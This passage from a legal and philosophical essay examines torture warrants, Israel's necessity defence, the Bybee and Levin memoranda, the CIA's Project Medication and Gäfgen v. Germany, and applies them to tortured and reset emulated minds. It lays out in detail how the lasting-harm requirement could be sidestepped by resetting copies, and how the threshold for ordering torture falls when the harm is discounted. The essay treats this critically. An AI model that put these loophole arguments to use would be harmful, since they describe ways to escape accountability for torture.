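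The American judge Richard Posner, whom Dershowitz quotes, expects the number to grow. He argues that if rules permit torture in defined circumstances, some officials will test the limits of the definition, and the practice will become regular. He would keep the ban but expect the authorities not to enforce it in extreme circumstances. Dershowitz replies that officials can stretch "extreme circumstances" just as far, with no one overseeing them. In *When torture is the least evil of terrible options*, published in Times Higher Education, he blames this kind of arrangement for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. American leaders announced an absolute ban while letting soldiers know they should do whatever it took to get information.

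A related worry is that a court's approval of torture could set a lasting precedent. When the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes in *Korematsu* (1944), Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that an unlawful military order ends with the emergency, while a court ruling that approves it stays in the law "like a loaded weapon". Dershowitz answers that lawyers now regard *Korematsu* as a disgrace, which they might not have done if the court had stayed silent. But that change of opinion came too late to help the people in the camps, and a court that approved torture might also take decades to regret it.

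Both sides appeal to American experience with wiretaps. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration could tap Martin Luther King's telephones on national security grounds without a warrant, and Dershowitz thinks no judge would have allowed it on such flimsy evidence. Before September 2001, government lawyers didn't apply for a warrant against Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at a flight school, because they expected a refusal. Scarry (2004), in *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz*, points out that the foreign intelligence surveillance court had refused one request out of about 25,000 in twenty-five years. It is hard to tell from this figure whether the court was too lenient, because a court that approves everything has the same record as one so strict that lawyers bring it only their best cases. The Moussaoui example suggests that some weak cases never reached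 the court.

Scarry's point about accountability is stronger. Officers who torture without a warrant would be as hard to catch as they are now, and the record left by those with a warrant would show torture that a judge had already excused. Search warrants have historically protected officers from claims of trespass in the same way. She adds that Amnesty, newspapers and official inquiries already document torture under a complete ban.

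She also doubts that a judge could identify the right prisoner. By her count, the United States had detained 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists in the two and a half years after September 2001. It had charged three of them with terrorism-related crimes, and courts had acquitted two. Officials might therefore be certain and wrong 4,999 times before they found the man who had the information. The lack of charges doesn't prove that all the others were harmless, but it does show that officials can suspect far more people than they have evidence against.

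The philosophers David Luban and Bob Brecher object to treating torture as a single act by one desperate officer. They argue that a state that wants someone to torture competently at short notice has to train him, which requires instructors, methods and a profession of torturers before any bomb has been planted. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, is more concerned about how permitting torture affects law. According to the law review article *Heaven*, he holds that law becomes corrupt in its essence when it allows torture. Kleinig, in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants*, similarly expects any official approval to weaken the moral restraints on torture, even if its purpose is to make torture rarer.

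Dershowitz admits that a warrant would lend some legitimacy to a horrible practice, but he thinks legitimating one specific practice is better than legitimating a general habit of ignoring the law. *Heaven* notes that Waldron's argument concerns only what the law may permit, so it leaves open whether an official might sometimes be justified in breaking the law.

### Keeping the ban and judging the official

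Gross (2004), in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?*, builds a proposal on that possibility. The law would still ban torture without exception. In a catastrophe an official might decide to break it, and the public would then decide how to respond. According to *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), a law professor's blog post about the article, the public could pardon or even praise the official. Gross calls this official disobedience and prefers it to approval in advance. An official who can't be sure of forgiveness has a reason to hold back in all but the most extreme cases.

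Scarry bases a test on the same uncertainty. An officer who says he is sure enough to torture a prisoner should ask whether he is also sure enough to go to prison for it. If he hesitates, he should reconsider how much he knows. She thinks this test is quicker and more accurate than finding a judge, unless the judge also agrees to go to jail. She says many people would give their lives to save a city, so it is odd to assume that nobody would save one without a promise of immunity.

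Dershowitz objects that a jury would judge the officer by his luck. Suppose two officers with equally good evidence each torture a suspect. One finds a bomb and is never charged, while the other finds nothing and goes to prison, although he had just as much reason to act. Dershowitz thinks courts should judge an officer by what he knew at the time. He also thinks the most senior official possible should make the decision. On 11 September 2001, American officials had to decide whether the air force could shoot down hijacked passenger planes, and nobody would have wanted to leave that to a junior pilot if there was time to ask someone more senior.

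A jury could be told to consider only what the officer knew, which would answer part of the first complaint. A harder problem is that the case may never reach a jury. *Torture Warrants and the Rule of Law*, a law review article that favours judging officials afterwards, concedes that this works only if the state prosecutes people who torture. It can fail, as it did in France when General Paul Aussaresses published a book describing the torture he had supervised in Algeria decades earlier. The authorities prosecuted him for justifying torture in the book, but not for the torture itself.

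### Israel since 1987

Few democracies have dealt with the question openly. Israel has done so for almost forty years and provides the best evidence of what happens to an exception once it exists.

In 1987 an Israeli government inquiry, the Landau Commission, chose the defence of necessity to bring Shin Bet's conduct within the law. It rejected both leaving that conduct in a "twilight zone" outside the law and the hypocrisy of declaring a ban and ignoring violations. The defence excuses someone who breaks the law to prevent serious harm that he can't otherwise avoid, as long as he does no more than is reasonably necessary and causes no disproportionate harm. Dershowitz, whose warrants the commission had rejected, called the defence unsuitable because it exists for emergencies that nobody could plan for, whereas Shin Bet was following a long-term policy. The Israeli version even covers harm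 to "honour or property". He also noticed that the commission refused to extend the defence to interrogators who had lied in court about their methods, although the interrogators considered the lies just as necessary as the force.

In September 1999 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that Shin Bet could not use these methods. But an interrogator who honestly believed that force was the only way to save lives in imminent danger could still plead necessity if prosecuted. Dershowitz thought this unfair to interrogators, who had to guess what a court would later decide. He nevertheless counts the judgment as a success for openness, because the court could confront the issue only after the commission had described it in public.

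Later events support him less. Sharon reports in *Shin Bet accused of torturing Palestinians to extract confessions; Israel rejects report* that the court further approved force in such circumstances in 2018. Between 2001 and 2024, people filed 1,680 complaints of abuse during Shin Bet interrogations. The Justice Ministry unit that examines these complaints recommended a criminal investigation in five cases, and none led to an indictment. So the officials who were supposed to be unsure how a court would judge them have almost never had to face one.

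A report by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel (PCATI) examined 42 of the group's own cases from 2016 to 2026, which it says are not a representative sample. It alleges that interrogators used sleep deprivation in 35 cases and physical violence in 24, and that 33 detainees confessed under torture or other unlawful methods. Two suspects were accused of planning to bomb a hotel, but the plot turned out not to exist. Another man, "R", repeatedly confessed to interrogators and retracted his confession at the police station, until he finally signed a confession. Months later, video footage showed that he had not been at the crime scene.

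The Justice Ministry totally rejects the report. It says it examines every complaint thoroughly, that the courts have rejected all petitions against the unit, and that people accused of terrorism have an interest in accusing their interrogators. Some complaints are no doubt false, but the authorities confirm that interrogators still use the exception. According to UA.News' *Rights group*, which relays a *Jerusalem Post* article, the unit acknowledged "enhanced" methods in 11 of the 37 PCATI complaints it had answered. It concluded that the risk of an imminent attack justified these methods and that they were not torture.

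The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, has repeatedly objected to the necessity defence. It raised the matter again after Israel assured it that the 1999 judgment banned brutal methods absolutely, and in 2016 it regretted that Israel had not supplied the information it wanted on how interrogators used the defence. In November 2025, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*, the committee was still concerned that the defence could excuse officials and that the rules allowed undisclosed "special means", so after almost four decades it still could not find out what the exception permitted.

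UN experts have also made much wider accusations since the attacks of 7 October 2023. Arab News' *UN watchdog urges Israel to probe Gaza ‘torture’ claims* (2025) reports that the Committee was deeply concerned about reports of a "de facto state policy" of organised torture, which is not a finding that such a policy exists. In March 2026, Francesca Albanese, a UN Special Rapporteur, went further and called torture "state doctrine" (United Nations, 2026). In May, Alice Jill Edwards, the Special Rapporteur on torture, recorded 52 incidents of torture or ill-treatment, 33 of sexual torture or abuse, and at least 94 reported deaths in custody that nobody had investigated (Bicer, *UN expert accuses Israel of ‘gross disregard’*, 2026). At the Committee's hearing in November 2025, Israel disputed the allegations of torture during interrogations (UN Geneva, *Examen d'Israël au CAT*, 2025).

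Much of this wider abuse has nothing to do with finding bombs, and it might have happened in a war even if Israel had never recognised an exception. The interrogation cases are better evidence about the exception. Critics can say that it spread beyond ticking-bomb cases, as Posner would have predicted, while Dershowitz can say that Israel never tried his proposal. PCATI alleges that interrogators get advance approval for "special measures", but under internal procedures, which are a poor substitute for an independent judge. The record is strong evidence against a defence that officials can invoke without a court testing it. It is weaker evidence against a strict warrant court, if a state at war could be relied on to keep one strict.

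### Warrants for copies

Copies would remove some of the practical objections to warrants. A judge who hears a case while a bomb is ticking has little time to think, but an emulated judge running 1,000 times faster than a human could spend almost a week on the case in ten minutes. A lawyer running at the same speed could argue for the suspect. The software could stop each run when the authorised time was up and log every question, pain signal and answer, so that an auditor could compare what the police did with what the judge allowed.

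The warrant would have to name the saved states the police may use and cap the total hours across all runs. If it instead allowed "one hour" with the suspect's copy, the police could start a thousand copies and claim that they had kept to the limit with each.

An auditor would also need to know that nobody had altered the log. He could start the copy from the same saved state, feed in the same questions and pain, and see whether it gives the same answers, but he would be torturing it again. A better method would be for the software to send the court a short code computed from the log during each run. If someone later changed a line, the code would no longer match, though this could not reveal a run on a machine that was never connected to the system.

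The judge's extra time also weakens the police's case for a warrant. If she can think for a week in ten minutes, they could have talked to the copy for a week in that time. A judge who takes seriously the condition that only torture will work should ask why they haven't, and refuse most applications.

Logging doesn't depend on warrants, because a law could ban the torture of copies and still require every machine that runs an emulation to keep such a log. Dershowitz could argue that officers won't document a crime against a human prisoner, so the state can get a record only by permitting the torture. But a machine running a copy could produce the record whether or not the officer wanted one. Dershowitz might reply that officers would then use an unregistered machine, but they could also do that after a judge refused them a warrant.

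Israel's experience suggests that the obstacle to keeping records of interrogations is seldom technical. UA.News reports that some interrogation rooms have transmitted video over a closed channel since 2018, and that an inspector sometimes watches at random. According to PCATI, nobody stores the video, so there is no full recording to check when a detainee and his interrogators disagree. In 2009, Scoop's *Complaints of Torture and no Investigation* listed Shin Bet's exemption from recording interrogations among the reasons complaints produced no result. A government that prefers not to keep video of human interrogations may also prefer not to keep logs of a copy's interrogation.

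If the log is missing, there is no other record of what was done to a reset copy. The 1,680 complaints in Israel exist because the prisoners remembered what had happened and could tell a lawyer. Even when the complaints fail, outsiders can count them and ask questions. A reset copy has no scars and no memory of the torture to report, and Amnesty can't interview it. "R" could at least take back his confession. If a copy did so, the police could restore it to its state just after it confessed and bring that version to court.

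Luban and Brecher's objection about training is somewhat weaker here, since a program could inflict the pain and the state wouldn't have to train torturers. But the need for people has also limited torture. The state has to find them, pay them and keep them quiet, they can refuse, and some of them eventually talk to journalists. Without them, the main expense of another run is computer time. Scarry's test is weaker too, because if the law doesn't count a copy as a person, an officer risks nothing by hurting it and has no reason to ask himself how sure he is.

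### How sure an official has to be

All of this affects how much evidence an official will want before ordering torture. Let *p* be the chance that the suspect knows where the bomb is, *B* the benefit of torturing him if he does, and *C* the harm that torture does to him. If the official orders torture whenever the expected benefit, *p* × *B*, is greater than *C*, then he needs *p* to be greater than *C*/*B*.

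If an official thinks the harm of torturing a suspect is half as large as the benefit of getthe information, he needs a more than 50% chance that the suspect has it. If he can torture a copy and reset it, and he believes that this does only a hundredth of the harm, the required chance falls to 0.5%, or one in 200. Among suspects who only just meet this standard, he will order the torture of copies of 199 people who know nothing for each one who knows.

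The average is less extreme, because some suspects are well above the minimum. Imagine that the police have scans of 1,110 people connected with a plot in varying degrees:

| Group | People | Chance that each knows | Expected number who know | Expected number who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close associates | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| Frequent contacts | 100 | 5% | 5 | 95 |
| Distant contacts | 1,000 | 0.6% | 6 | 994 |

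The official orders the torture of the ten close associates under the 50% rule, and of copies of all 1,110 people under the 0.5% rule. The lower threshold adds 11 people who know something and 1,089 who don't. If the police needed only one person to talk to find the bomb, the six close associates who knew might have been enough, and going on to the distant contacts would add far less benefit than his formula assumes.

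Someone who decides by adding up harms may see nothing wrong with the lower threshold in itself. At the old margin, the official tortured two people for each one who knew, and at the new margin he tortures 200 copies at a hundredth of the harm each. The total harm for each person who knows is the same. But the new threshold is too low if he has underestimated the harm to each copy. If a tenth of the original harm remains despite the reset, because the copy still goes through the pain, he should require a 5% chance that the suspect knows. At 0.5%, he would do ten times as much harm as he could expect to prevent.

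He would make the same mistake if he counted the harm of one run and then ordered many. If each run does a hundredth of the harm of torturing the suspect himself, a hundred runs do as much harm as torturing him once, so the required chance should go back up to 50%. If he forgets this, 19,900 copies of the 199 people who know nothing will be tortured.

Adding up harms also leaves out whether the victims have done anything to make themselves liable. McMahan's allowance for reasonable mistakes about known terrorists doesn't cover these victims, because nobody could reasonably believe that a person with one chance in 200 of knowing does know. Most of the distant contacts may have done nothing worse than make a phone call, and inflicting less pain on them doesn't make them responsible for the bomb.

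If the official gave the harm of torture a hundredth of its original weight, he still could not justify torturing copies of everyone in a group like Scarry's, where one prisoner in 5,000 has the information. He would have to divide the weight by 2,500. But if he believes that a reset undoes the harm completely, he gives it no weight, and any chance that a prisoner has the information is enough. He could then order the torture of a copy of everyone in the city whose scan he can get.

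A warrant court could stop this by insisting on a fixed standard, for example that the suspect must be more likely than not to have the information, however little harm the police say they will do. Officials would find the rule hard to accept, because the judge would have to refuse a warrant to torture the copy of a man with a 40% chance of knowing, even though on their figures the torture would do 80 times as much good as harm. She would have trouble explaining her refusal if the amount of pain were her only reason for having the rule.

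## The 2002 Bybee memorandum applied to a mind that can be reset

A government can avoid asking a judge for permission to torture by having its lawyers decide that what it plans is not torture. The United States Justice Department did this in the summer of 2002. Its lawyers were thinking only of human prisoners, but the statute they were interpreting counts mental suffering as torture only if it causes lasting harm, and a copy that interrogators reset after an hour has no lasting harm.

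### What the lawyers decided

The Bybee memorandum is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002). The office advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Its head, Jay Bybee, addressed the memorandum to Alberto Gonzales, President George W. Bush's legal counsel. Gonzales had asked what standards applied to interrogations abroad. Critics often treat Bybee's subordinate John Yoo as the real author. According to Truthout's *The Torture Memo John Yoo Should Have Written*, the official who reviewed an internal report on Yoo's work found that Yoo had shown "poor judgment" but did not refer him for discipline.

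On the same day, 1 August 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002) applied the office's reading of the statute to a particular prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. It advised the CIA that the agency's plan for him, which included waterboarding and putting insects in a box with him, would not break the statute.

Section 2340 defines torture as an act by someone with official authority who specifically intends to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering on a person in his custody or control. Torture committed outside the United States is punishable by up to twenty years in prison, or by death if the victim dies.

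Bybee first narrowed this definition. The statute doesn't define "severe" physical pain, so he took a standard from laws on health benefits, which list severe pain among the signs of a medical emergency. He concluded that physical pain counts as torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a "serious physical injury, such as organ failure".

For mental pain, Congress had written a definition of its own. It requires "prolonged mental harm" resulting from at least one of these causes:

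- severe physical pain or suffering, or the threat of it;
- drugs or other procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", or the threat of them;
- the threat of imminent death;
- the threat that another person will imminently suffer death, severe physical pain, or such drugs or procedures.

Bybee gave "lasting for months or even years" as an example of "prolonged" harm. He suggested that post-traumatic stress disorder might qualify, but said the strain of a long, intense police interrogation would not.

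He also read "specifically intended" strictly. In theory, an interrogator who knew that severe pain would follow was not guilty unless causing it was his precise objective. Bybee admitted, however, that a jury would probably infer the intent from the knowledge. An interrogator who honestly believed that his methods would cause no prolonged mental harm had a complete defence, which he could support by consulting experts or reviewing past experience.

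Bybee then offered defences for interrogators who broke the statute even on this reading. He argued that Congress could no more regulate the President's interrogation of enemy fighters than it could regulate troop movements in battle. If a court disagreed, the interrogator could plead necessity or self-defence. Bybee's case for necessity is close to the ticking-bomb argument, because the defence grows stronger as officials become more certain that the prisoner knows something and as the attack becomes more likely and more deadly. He thought any harm to the prisoner "would pale to insignificance" beside an attack that could kill hundreds or thousands.

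In 1999, Israel's Supreme Court allowed interrogators to plead necessity. Bybee inferred that the judges did not consider the methods torture, because the Convention against Torture rules out any such excuse for torture. Ten pages later he argued that American interrogators could plead necessity even for torture, because Congress had left the Convention's rule out of the statute. He could hold both views, since one concerns a treaty and the other a domestic law, but American courts would then be accepting an excuse that the United States had agreed by treaty to reject.

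The necessity defence would be harder to plead for torturing a copy. Bybee says it fails if the interrogator knows of another option that would do less harm, and police with a fast-running copy usually have one, such as three weeks of patient questioning. Self-defence requires an attacker, so that defence depends on whether the bomber's responsibility passes to his copy. The argument from presidential power would apply to copies as easily as to human prisoners, because it doesn't depend on what anyone suffers.

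### The withdrawal and the later limits

Newspapers published details of the memorandum in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. On 30 December, Daniel Levin, then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed its replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). He rejected the comparison with organ failure, pointing out that the health laws treat severe pain as a warning that an untreated patient might lose an organ and do not specify how much pain is severe.

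| | Bybee, 2002 | Levin, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe physical pain | As intense as the pain of serious injury | Can be less intense than that |
| Physical suffering without severe pain | Not a separate category | Can be torture if it is intense and persists |
| Prolonged mental harm | Months or years, for example | Must last, but not necessarily for months |
| Intent | Pain must be the precise objective | No exact test, but a good motive is no excuse |

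Levin left out the Bybee memorandum's discussion of presidential power and legal defenses for torture. He called it unnecessary because the President had forbidden torture, and he did not say whether it had been wrong. He added in a footnote that he had reviewed the office's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not think any of their conclusions would change. The new standard therefore changed much less for the CIA than it appeared to.

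President Barack Obama went further in January 2009 with Executive Order 13491, which limited military and CIA interrogators to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual. He also told officials not to rely on the Justice Department's interpretations of interrogation law issued under Bush after September 2001, including Levin's. In 2015 Congress wrote the manual's limits into a statute covering anyone the United States holds in an armed conflict, so a president can't remove them with a new order.

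Unlike a definition of torture, a list of permitted methods rules out every other method whether or not the prisoner remembers it afterwards, so a reset would make no difference. But the 2015 law wouldn't protect the copy of an ordinary criminal suspect, who isn't being held in an armed conflict, and a court might decide that a copy is not an "individual" under it. The words "prolonged mental harm" come from the torture statute itself, and they remained there after the order, the 2015 law and the withdrawal of Bybee's memorandum.

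### Whether a copy's pain is physical

Suppose an American officer abroad burns the simulated hand of a suspect's copy. The program sends the model brain the signals that a burned hand would send. (The officer could argue that the torture statute applies only if the computer is abroad too. Levin notes that other laws cover torture inside the United States, but the obvious ones, such as assault laws, protect bodies. An agency might therefore keep its copies in a data centre in Virginia.) If a court accepts that the copy is a person in the officer's custody, it must then decide whether this pain is physical or mental.

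The officer's lawyer would argue that the copy has no body, and would point to Levin's opinion, which uses dictionaries to define "physical" as relating to the body as distinguished from the mind. The prosecutor could reply that the copy feels a burn in its hand, not grief or fear, and that when people feel pain in a hand they have lost, we don't call it mental anguish just because the hand is missing. She could add that the statute forbids severe pain whether or not it leaves an injury. Even Bybee's test compares only the intensity of the pain, so a copy could meet it without having organs that could fail.

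The prosecutor has the better argument, at least if the copy has a simulated body. If her argument is accepted, torture does not require lasting harm, and an officer who intended severe physical pain has committed it even if he resets the copy a second later. The same holds on Bybee's reading as well as Levin's, provided the pain was intense enough.

Nobody can measure precisely how intense a human prisoner's pain is. Levin quotes a pain specialist who wrote that there is no objective way to quantify pain, so doctors depend on what patients say and how they behave. To set a copy's nerve signals just below Bybee's threshold, an interrogator would first have to find out where that threshold lay for this suspect by putting a copy through something like organ failure.

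### When no harm lasts

The reset matters if the court decides that everything a copy feels is mental, or if the interrogators use only terror. Suppose they tell a copy that they will delete it in one minute, count down, stop at the last second, repeat this for an hour, and then reset the copy. Bybee accepted that mock executions threaten imminent death. If deletion counts as death, the interrogators have committed one of the acts on the statute's list.

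The statute also requires prolonged mental harm, which a reset copy would not have. Bybee wrote in his conclusion, reproduced in Mormonr's *Jay Bybee's memo providing legal groundwork for "enhanced interrogation techniques"* (2021), that severe mental pain "requires suffering not just at the moment of infliction". Levin shortened the time that harm must last but kept the requirement. He cites a case about people whom gunmen had held overnight and repeatedly threatened with death. The court rejected their claim of torture under a similar law because they had not alleged any lasting damage. After a reset, a copy would have no lasting damage to allege either, however terrible the hour of interrogation had been, and the interrogators could repeat the process a thousand times.

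An interrogator who let a single run go on too long could still break the law. Levin notes that harm can become prolonged while the mistreatment continues. In his example, an armed group kidnapped a 14-year-old boy, drugged him and threatened him with death for three to four years. A court found that he had suffered prolonged mental harm during that time. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through three years in about 26 hours, and a month in 44 minutes. The statute doesn't specify whether to count the copy's time or the interrogator's, but the copy's time seems the natural measure because the harm is to its mind. An interrogator could stay within the law by resetting the copy more often.

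He would also have a strong answer on intent. Someone who plans to reset the copy doesn't intend lasting harm, and he can check that the reset worked by comparing the copy's data with the saved file. If he had meant to break the copy for good and a superior then ordered the reset, he might still be guilty, because Levin reads the statute as requiring only the intention to cause lasting harm. Whether the same hour of terror is a crime could therefore depend on what the interrogator had planned to do afterward.

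The CIA sought similar reassurance about human prisoners. Before interrogators used harsh methods on Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri in November 2002, a psychologist at headquarters reviewed the plan. According to the CIA's *Summary and Reflections of Chief of Medical Services on OMS Participation* (2018), he agreed that there was no evidence the methods would do "severe, profound, or permanent harm". The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that won the release of this internal history in court, quotes the history's conclusion that the whole programme was "reassuringly free of enduring physical or psychological effects". The ACLU calls this wilful blindness and says the programme left "broken bodies and traumatized minds". Other doctors can challenge such a claim by examining human survivors, but the claim would be true of a copy that had suffered and then been reset.

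A prosecutor might argue that the reset itself is the harm. Bybee's examples of profound disruption include a drug-induced dementia in which someone can't retain new information or recall things that used to matter to him. The loss of an hour is permanent in a sense, but a reset copy can remember and learn as well as before and has lost only the interrogation, so this argument probably fails. Deleting the copy wouldn't leave prolonged harm either, because nobody would be left to suffer it. An officer who terrorised a human prisoner for an hour and then killed him would at least face a murder charge.

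### The treaty and the American understanding

The Convention against Torture covers severe suffering "whether physical or mental" and does not require lasting harm. If a copy is a person, the hour of countdowns would therefore be torture under the Convention, whatever the copy remembered. The requirement of lasting harm comes from a formal understanding that the United States attached when it joined.

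The Reagan administration, which sent the treaty to the Senate in 1988, proposed to limit torture to acts that inflict "excruciating and agonizing" pain. Critics thought this set the bar too high. The first Bush administration dropped the phrase and instead defined mental suffering as prolonged mental harm from the four causes. The Senate accepted this in 1990, the United States deposited it with its ratification in October 1994, and Congress copied it almost word for word into the statute. (Bybee misquotes the understanding as requiring "prolonged mental pain". That version would at least have covered a copy in anguish for three weeks before its reset.)

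The officials who proposed the change reasonably wanted the criminal law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Mark Richard of the Justice Department doubted that the treaty's wording was clear enough, and told senators that there was no international consensus on how much mental suffering amounted to torture.

For humans, lasting harm is also fairly good evidence of how bad the treatment was. Levin describes four men who won a case against a man who had tortured them. Years later they still had anxiety, nightmares or flashbacks, which kept them from working or made work harder. Their condition helped the court see what they had been through. A reset removes this evidence without making the treatment any milder. The test is imperfect even for humans, since some people recover quickly from terrible things.

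Levin holds that the understanding limits what the United States owes under the treaty. The Office of Legal Counsel had drawn the practical conclusion in 2002 when, according to its *Summary of Advice on Interrogations*, it advised Gonzales that a method that didn't break the American statute wouldn't violate the Convention either. On that view, the hour of countdowns followed by a reset would break neither. A state that had joined the Convention without such an understanding could call the hour torture under the same treaty.

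The Convention also requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture, and terrorising a copy might come under that rule. But the United States also limited this duty to treatment that its own constitution forbids. Bybee stressed that the treaty doesn't require states to make treatment short of torture a crime.

### Threatening the original with the torture of his copies

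Suppose the original is alive in a cell abroad. An officer shows him his copy on a screen and says he will burn it until the prisoner tells him where the bomb is. The statute's clause on threats to another person seems to apply. Bybee wrote that the prisoner and the other person need no relationship, that carrying out the threat counts as well as making it, and that a court should judge a threat as a reasonable person in the prisoner's position would. The threatened harm is imminent because the officer can start burning the copy immediately.

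If the copy is a separate person whose pain is physical, the officer's threat falls under the clause. If its pain is only mental, the threat does not, because the clause lists death, severe physical pain and profound disruption of the mind, and Levin treats that list as complete. The clause would then apply only if the officer threatened something on the list. Threatening to delete the copy would qualify if deletion is death.

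If the copy and the original are the same person, the copy isn't "another person". The officer is then threatening the suspect himself with pain, which the statute covers separately, again provided that a copy's pain is physical. If the copy isn't a person at all, the threat is legally more like a threat to kill the suspect's dog, which might distress him terribly but isn't on the statute's list.

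In each case the prosecutor would still have to prove prolonged mental harm. Unlike his copies, the original cannot be reset, so he may remember the screams for years. If the interrogators go back to their countdowns and make him watch, intending to leave him with lasting harm, then they have tortured him under the statute without touching him, provided that deletion is death. They have not tortured the copy under the statute, because it suffered no prolonged harm once it forgot the hour it had spent expecting to die every minute.

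The intention would be hard to prove, because the officer wants an address and could claim he expected the man to give in at once. Levin rules out part of this defence, since an interrogator can't excuse torture by arguing that the victim could have avoided it by cooperating. But he doesn't settle whether knowing that lasting harm is practically certain is enough to establish intention.

Interrogators could also reverse the threat and tell the copy that they will burn the original. The clause on threats to another person fits this case best, because the original is plainly a separate person with a body that can burn. But if the interrogators reset the copy afterwards, it suffers no prolonged harm, and the original may never learn of the threat.

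### Project Medication

The CIA once considered questioning human prisoners under a drug that can make people forget. According to the agency's medical history, the length and intensity of Abu Zubaydah's interrogation surprised its doctors, who began to wonder whether drugs would be a gentler method. They informally called their review of the idea Project Medication.

A CIA article from 1961 had concluded that no truth serum existed. Barbiturates could loosen a prisoner's defences, but what he said would be mixed with fantasy and deception. Their main use was to make him think he had revealed more than he had. The CIA had also experimented with LSD in its MKULTRA programme, and Soviet researchers seemed to have found nothing particularly useful either. In October 2002 the medical office discussed the question with three of its psychiatrists, who spent the next two or three months reading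 the literature. They weren't optimistic but thought the idea deserved more study.

The doctors preferred midazolam, a sedative sold as Versed, because it was among the safest drugs of its kind and the easiest to reverse. The history also mentions that it causes some amnesia and describes this as sometimes desirable. So the doctors saw forgetting as a possible advantage, but only as a side effect, and the history doesn't explain what they thought it would be good for. Nothing in it suggests that they wanted amnesia to prevent "prolonged mental harm" and so stay within the statute. The ACLU says the doctors "wanted to use" the drug, but according to the history, they thought it might be worth a trial if they first had unequivocal legal approval.

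The doctors saw at least two legal obstacles. One was the ban on medical experiments on prisoners, and the other was the ban on using mind-altering drugs that profoundly disrupt the senses. They thought the second was aimed at hallucinogens such as LSD and weren't sure that it covered a sedative. Bybee had already written that the statute forbade only drugs with an extreme effect, so his office might well have approved. The lawyers at the CIA's counterterrorism centre didn't want to raise another issue with the Justice Department, and the medical office shelved the project in early 2003.

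The doctors later noticed a drawback of midazolam. Interrogators increased the pressure on prisoners who deliberately gave false information, but a man who had spoken under the drug could plausibly claim not to know what he had said. Interrogators who reset a copy would have the same problem, because the copy wouldn't remember lying in an earlier run.

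## What an absolute ban leaves open

International law allows no exception to the ban on torture, whatever the emergency. If a government can't argue that its interrogation of a copy falls short of torture, it therefore does better to argue that the ban doesn't protect copies at all.

### Absolute, non-derogable and peremptory

Lawyers use three terms for the strength of the ban, and each rules out a different excuse.

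An absolute ban has no exceptions, so nobody can justify a breach by its aim or its benefits. The right to life is not absolute in this sense. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets the police kill someone if absolutely necessary to defend another person from unlawful violence. Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, has no such clause. A police marksman may shoot a kidnapper who is about to kill a child, but his colleagues may not hurt the same kidnapper in a cell to find out where the child is. Steinhoff challenges this difference with his argument from self-defence.

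A non-derogable ban is one that a state can't suspend. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 15 of the European Convention let governments suspend many of their duties, such as respecting freedom of assembly, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. Both articles list exceptions to this power, including the ban on torture (Article 7 of the Covenant and Article 3 of the European Convention). A right can be among these exceptions without being absolute. Under the Covenant, for example, states can't suspend freedom of religion, but they can limit how people practise their religion if public safety requires it.

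Article 2(2) of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984) provides that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war and public emergency, can justify torture. The UN Committee against Torture accordingly describes the ban as absolute and non-derogable. Article 2(3) adds that an order from a superior officer or a public authority does not justify torture either. An officer who tortured someone under one of Dershowitz's proposed warrants could therefore not use the warrant as a defence under the Convention.

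A peremptory norm is a rule of general international law that states can't set aside by treaty. If two governments agreed to torture each other's suspects, their treaty would be void. The ban on torture also binds states that never joined the Convention. Not every absolute and non-derogable rule has this status. The Covenant forbids states to jail people merely because they can't pay a contractual debt, even in an emergency. Few lawyers would call that rule peremptory.

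The International Court of Justice recognised the ban on torture as peremptory in *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), a dispute over Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad living in Senegal. Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute him for torture or extradite him. Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the alleged acts. The court held that this didn't matter, because every state that has joined the Convention against Torture has a legal interest in seeing the others investigate and prosecute suspected torturers on their territory. Judge Cançado Trindade wrote in his separate opinion that the court was right to acknowledge the ban's peremptory status.

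That status didn't extend to every duty connected with the ban. According to the International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal*, the court held that Senegal's duty to prosecute covered only acts committed after the Convention took effect there in June 1987.

If the Convention protects copies, an officer who tortured one could face prosecution in any member state he visited. If that state did nothing, any other member could take up the matter, even if none of its own citizens had been copied.

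All three terms concern excuses for torture. They don't define torture, which is why the narrowed American definition could make such a difference, and they don't settle whom the ban protects.

### A kidnapping in Frankfurt

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) concerns the closest real parallel to the ticking bomb. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat in Frankfurt and suffocated him. He left a note at the parents' home demanding a million euros and hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive away. Three nights later the police watched him collect the ransom, and that afternoon they arrested him at Frankfurt airport.

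Gäfgen told the police that another kidnapper was holding the boy. After half an hour with a lawyer, he named two men and said they had hidden the boy in a hut by a lake. By the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, believed that the boy, if he was still alive, was in great danger from hunger and cold. He ordered an officer named Ennigkeit to threaten Gäfgen with considerable pain and, if necessary, to subject him to it. A specially trained officer would come by helicopter and inflict the pain without leaving marks, and a police doctor had agreed to supervise. Daschner also sent for a "truth serum". Ennigkeit made the threat, and about ten minutes later Gäfgen told him where the body was.

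Gäfgen later claimed that Ennigkeit had also hit him, shaken him and threatened him with sexual abuse. Neither the German courts nor the European judges found these claims proven.

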